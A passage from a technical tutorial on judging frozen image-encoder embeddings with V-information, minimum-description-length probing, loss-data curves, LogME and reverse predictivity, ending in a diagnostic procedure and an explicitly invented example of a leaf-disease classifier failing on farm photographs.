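I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

With two equally common classes, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best head in the family always gives the right class a probability of 0.9, H_V(Y | Z) is 0.15 bits, so the family can extract 0.85 bits of information about Y from Z.

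V-information can change completely with the choice of family. In the earlier example, cows form tight clusters at two opposite corners of a square and camels at the other two. The best linear head gives every image a probability of 50%, so the linear V-information is zero. Suppose the embedding also includes a third number, the product of the first two, which is close to 1 for cows and −1 for camels. The linear V-information then rises to almost 1 bit, although the mutual information is unchanged. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds nothing to its content but makes it far more useful to a reader. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a label in a highly nonlinear form.

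V-information has two drawbacks for diagnosing a failed head. It uses the best head for whatever data it describes, so on target data it measures what a refitted head could do and ignores the source head. It also assumes the whole distribution is known. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from n labelled images, but the bound is loose for small samples. With 200 images and natural log-probabilities between −5 and 5, the part of the bound that doesn't depend on the family is 2.5 bits at 90% confidence, while a two-class label carries at most 1 bit of information.

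### Counting labels as well as errors

Description length takes the number of labels into account. Suppose Alice has the embeddings and labels of n images, Bob has only the embeddings, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use the size of this message to score a representation. In their "online" version:

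1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Alice and Bob both train the same head on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the head's probabilities to encode the next block. A label that the head gave a probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent and repeat.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their embeddings)

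where p_i is the head trained on the first i blocks.

For example, the labels for 80 images in two classes might be sent in blocks of 10, 10, 20 and 40. If the successive heads give the right labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the message takes 10 + 5.1 + 6.4 + 6.1 ≈ 27.7 bits. With another encoder, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The final head is just as good, but the message takes 40.8 bits because learning was slower.

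A second version encodes the head itself. It chooses a distribution β over the head's weights and adds the cost of describing them to the cost of the labels:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(y_i | z_i)

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far β departs from α. A head that needs many precisely set weights makes the message longer.

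Voita and Titov tested both versions on ELMo, a language model, by predicting words' parts of speech. As a control, they gave each distinct word a random tag that a head could learn only by memorising words. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the meaningless random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten settings of the head, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

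They also replaced the weights above the lowest layer with random ones. In a similar part-of-speech test, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the message grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The two codes usually agreed, with one exception on coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing). For the second layer, the weight-based code was slightly longer for the trained model than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), while the online code was shorter for the trained model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats Blier and Ollivier's finding that online codes give much tighter estimates. Online codes are also easier to implement, since they only require training an ordinary head several times.

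Description length still depends on the number of labels. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, recommend looking at the whole curve of L(n), a head's loss on new images after training on n labels. The usual probe score is one point on this curve, and description length is the area under the curve up to n. They compared three representations of handwritten digits: features from a network trained on CIFAR-10, the raw pixels, and features from an autoencoder trained on the digits.

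| | CIFAR-10 network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 60 labels | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Loss with 31,936 labels | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length with 31,936 labels | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

The autoencoder goes from best to worst as labels are added. At 31,936 labels the pixels have the lower loss, but description length still ranks the autoencoder above them because it measures the area under the loss curve, which includes the early losses.

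Whitney and colleagues instead fix a target loss ε and measure what it costs to reach it. The sample complexity in the table's last row is the smallest n with L(n) ≤ ε. Their other measure, surplus description length, is the area of the curve above ε:

Σ max(0, L(n) − ε)

If no head reaches the target with the available labels, both measures give only a lower bound, and reporting that bound is more honest than ranking the encoders. Both measures still depend on the kind of head and how it is trained. Sample complexity can also be defined by an accuracy threshold, so a team that needs 90% accuracy can estimate how many target labels each encoder would require.

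### Scoring an encoder without training a head

You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, address a different problem, which is choosing among many pretrained models before fine-tuning one. They put a linear model on the frozen embeddings but don't commit to a single set of weights. Instead, they average the probability of the labels over all weights, with a Gaussian prior that favours small ones. For n images with D-dimensional embeddings in the rows of a matrix F, and a vector y of numerical labels, the logarithm of this average is

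(n/2) log β + (D/2) log α − (n/2) log 2π − (β/2)‖Fm − y‖² − (α/2)‖m‖² − ½ log|A|

where A = αI + βFᵀF and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀy. The vector m holds the average weights after fitting, α controls how strongly the prior favours small weights, and β is the precision of the predictions. The algorithm alternates between computing m and updating α and β, usually for no more than three rounds, and divides the result by n. For classification, it treats each class as a separate 0-or-1 label and averages the scores.

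LogME penalises a fit that needs large or finely tuned weights, so it resists overfitting without a separate test set. Kaichao You and colleagues report that it is up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning every candidate. However, the score has no fixed chance level. If an embedding contains nothing useful except a constant, the model can predict only the class frequencies. With two classes and many images, LogME is then about −0.73 if the classes are equally common and 0.89 if one makes up 1% of the images. Scores are therefore comparable only on the same labelled images, and a shuffled-label score should accompany them.

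LogME aims to predict accuracy after fine-tuning, which changes the embedding. Marks and colleagues found that fine-tuning each encoder on 10% of ImageNet's labels predicted how the encoders would rank after fine-tuning on new datasets better than k-NN or a linear probe did. A team that plans to keep the encoder frozen should evaluate it without fine-tuning.

### What a good linear probe leaves open

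In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue that a successful probe is weak evidence about how an encoder organises images. A linear head can approximate almost any smooth function of the input if it has enough random nonlinear features. In their simulation with two underlying factors, a linear readout from an untrained network recovered both factors almost perfectly once the network had about 100 features.

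They therefore also measure reverse predictivity, the share of the embedding's total variance that a linear function of the known factors can predict. For r independent factors, it can't exceed the share of variance in the embedding's r leading principal components, the directions in which the embedding varies most. Dividing reverse predictivity by this upper bound makes encoders easier to compare.

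One study rendered scenes with four people and two animals and tried to recover the 12 coordinates of their positions from frozen DINOv3 class tokens. A linear head explained 88% of the variance in the positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the embedding. An untrained copy of the encoder scored 33% and 2% on the same two measures. A better-tuned head raised the 33% to 66%, which shows how much a baseline can depend on tuning. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained encoder reached 35% of its ceiling and the untrained one reached 5%.

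Reverse predictivity helps explain why nearest neighbours and heads give different results. In the earlier example with 101 numbers, where a linear head succeeded and nearest neighbours failed, the animal accounts for only about 0.01% of the variance.

A third test trains the linear head on one drawing style and applies it to the other. For averaged DINOv3 patch embeddings, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. Even with its predictions rescaled to suit the new style, the head explained only 16% of the variance in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other. The head's performance within one style was therefore a poor guide to its performance on the other.

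Low reverse predictivity isn't a defect in itself. Larger DINOv3 models recovered the positions better, but the positions explained less of the variance in their representations, as one would expect from encoders that represent many other things. On two standard benchmarks, trained encoders predicted the factors better than untrained ones but had lower reverse predictivity.

In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) studied encoders that learn by filling in masked parts of images. They found that some of the strongest directions in the patch embeddings encode a patch's position, such as left or right, and respond almost identically to photographs and synthetic noise. They used this similarity to identify the directions and removed them without any training.

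For MAE, one of the six masked-image encoders tested, a vote among the neighbours of individual patches improved from 59.3% to 60.6% on ImageNet and from 16.4% to 19.1% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal species. A linear probe on MAE's averaged patches improved only from 50.60% to 50.63% on ImageNet. The probe can assign almost no weight to the position directions, which a neighbour search can't do.

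Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues conclude that trained heads are unsuitable for detecting this noise. That is right for a team that will search by similarity, but the noise does little harm if the team will deploy a trained head. It also has little effect on whole images. When k-NN used averaged patches, as the linear probe did, removing the directions improved ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.33 points for any encoder.

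### A procedure for diagnosing a failed head

The following procedure combines the methods and controls discussed so far. It is not an established standard, and nobody has validated it as a whole.

1. **Separate the labels.** Divide the labelled target images into a fitting set and a test set. Keep all images from one patient, slide or photographer on the same side.
2. **Fix the embedding.** Choose the layer, the token, the scaling, the distance and k on source data or the fitting set, never on the test labels. Use the same embedding for every measurement, and start with the one the source head receives.
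3. **Test the source head.** Report accuracy on source and target data, with AUROC for two-class problems. If AUROC is still high but accuracy is not, adjust the threshold before anything else.
4. **Test the source neighbours.** Classify the target test images by a vote among source images. Count how often the vote is right when the head is wrong, and the reverse.
5. **Measure target agreement.** Find each test image's neighbours in the fitting set and subtract the chance level.
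6. **Refit the head at several label counts.** For example, use 5, 20, 80 and 300 labels per class, with at least five random draws for each of the smaller counts. Plot test accuracy against the number of labels.
7. **Run the controls.** Repeat steps 5 and 6 with shuffled fitting labels and with an untrained encoder of the same design. Also repeat step 5 with neighbours from a matched domain, or with the query's own domain excluded.
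8. **Report groups and intervals.** Give the score of the worst group and the number of images in it.

Together, the controls check for leakage, simple visual cues and matches that come from a shared domain.

Confidence intervals should reflect how the images were collected. A thousand images from five hospitals are still a sample of only five hospitals, so resampling should be done by hospital. The lowest group score also tends to underestimate that group's true accuracy, because a group can score lowest partly by chance. If ten groups of 50 images all have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest observed accuracy will be about 71% on average.

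The table gives the most likely interpretation when the source head has failed. "Low" means close to the controls, and "high" means clearly above them.

| Source neighbours | Target agreement | Refitted head | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The head misuses an embedding that still works | Replace the head, using source labels |
| Low | High | High | The classes separate, but source labels don't identify them | Collect target labels and refit |
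| Low | Low | High | The class makes only a small difference to the embedding | Refit, then test on a second target collection |
| Low | High | Low | The head has too few labels or needs a curved boundary | Use target neighbours or a more flexible head |
| Low | Low | Low, but rising with more labels | The test is inconclusive | Collect more labels |
| Low | Low | Low and flat | This embedding has little usable class information | Try another layer or the patches, then another encoder |

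Low label agreement with source neighbours but high agreement with target neighbours can also mean that the target annotators define the classes differently. Those annotators can relabel a hundred source images to check this. If the high target agreement disappears when the neighbours come from other domains, it came from the shared domain, and the table's row for low agreement applies.

### An invented case

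The numbers in this example are invented. A team has trained a linear head on the class token of a frozen encoder to recognise diseased leaves, using 20,000 greenhouse photographs. The head is right on 96% of new greenhouse photographs but only 58% of photographs taken on farms. The team needs 85% accuracy on new farms. It has 100 labelled photographs from each of 12 farms, and half of the photographs show disease. It uses six farms for fitting and six for testing.

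| Measurement on the six test farms | Result |
|---|---|
| Source head | 58% accuracy, AUROC 0.62 |
| Vote among greenhouse photographs | 61% |
| Agreement with photographs from the fitting farms, k = 10 | 0.80 |
| The same with shuffled labels | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| The same with an untrained encoder | 0.56 |
| Refitted linear head, 5, 20, 80 and 300 labels per class | 66%, 78%, 85%, 88% |
| Refitted linear head on an untrained encoder, 300 per class | 63% |

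The AUROC is low, so changing the threshold alone would not fix the problem. Replacing the head with a greenhouse vote wouldn't help much either, because it would correct the head's errors on 90 photographs but introduce new errors on 72.

Target agreement is well above both controls, and every neighbour comes from a different farm, so a shared camera or field can't easily explain the agreement. The farm annotators relabel 100 greenhouse photographs and match the original labels on 97, so the definition of disease hasn't changed. This is the case in the second row of the table, and the team needs a head trained on farm labels.

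Before refitting, the team considers the other options. An earlier layer, chosen on the fitting farms, gives 87% with 300 labels per class, so changing layers gains nothing. A second encoder gives 90%, but its advantage over the first ranges from −3 to +9 points across farms. The average advantage is too uncertain to justify switching, with a 95% interval of about −2 to +6 points.

The refitted head's accuracy on the six test farms is 76%, 86%, 89%, 91%, 92% and 94%, an average of 88%. Treating the 600 photographs as independent would give a 95% interval of about ±3 points around that average. Treating the farms as the units gives ±7 points, or 81% to 95%. Because this interval extends below 85%, the team can't yet claim 85% accuracy on new farms.

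The team decides to keep the encoder and the layer, replace the source head with the refitted one for a trial, and spend its labelling budget on more farms. Going from 80 to 300 labels per class added only three points, so more photographs from the same farms would probably add little. Adding 18 test farms with 100 photographs each would narrow the interval to about ±3 points if farms continue to vary as much. That would be just enough to establish an average of at least 85% if the observed average stays at 88%. If it falls below 85%, the team can compare the second encoder on the same 24 farms.
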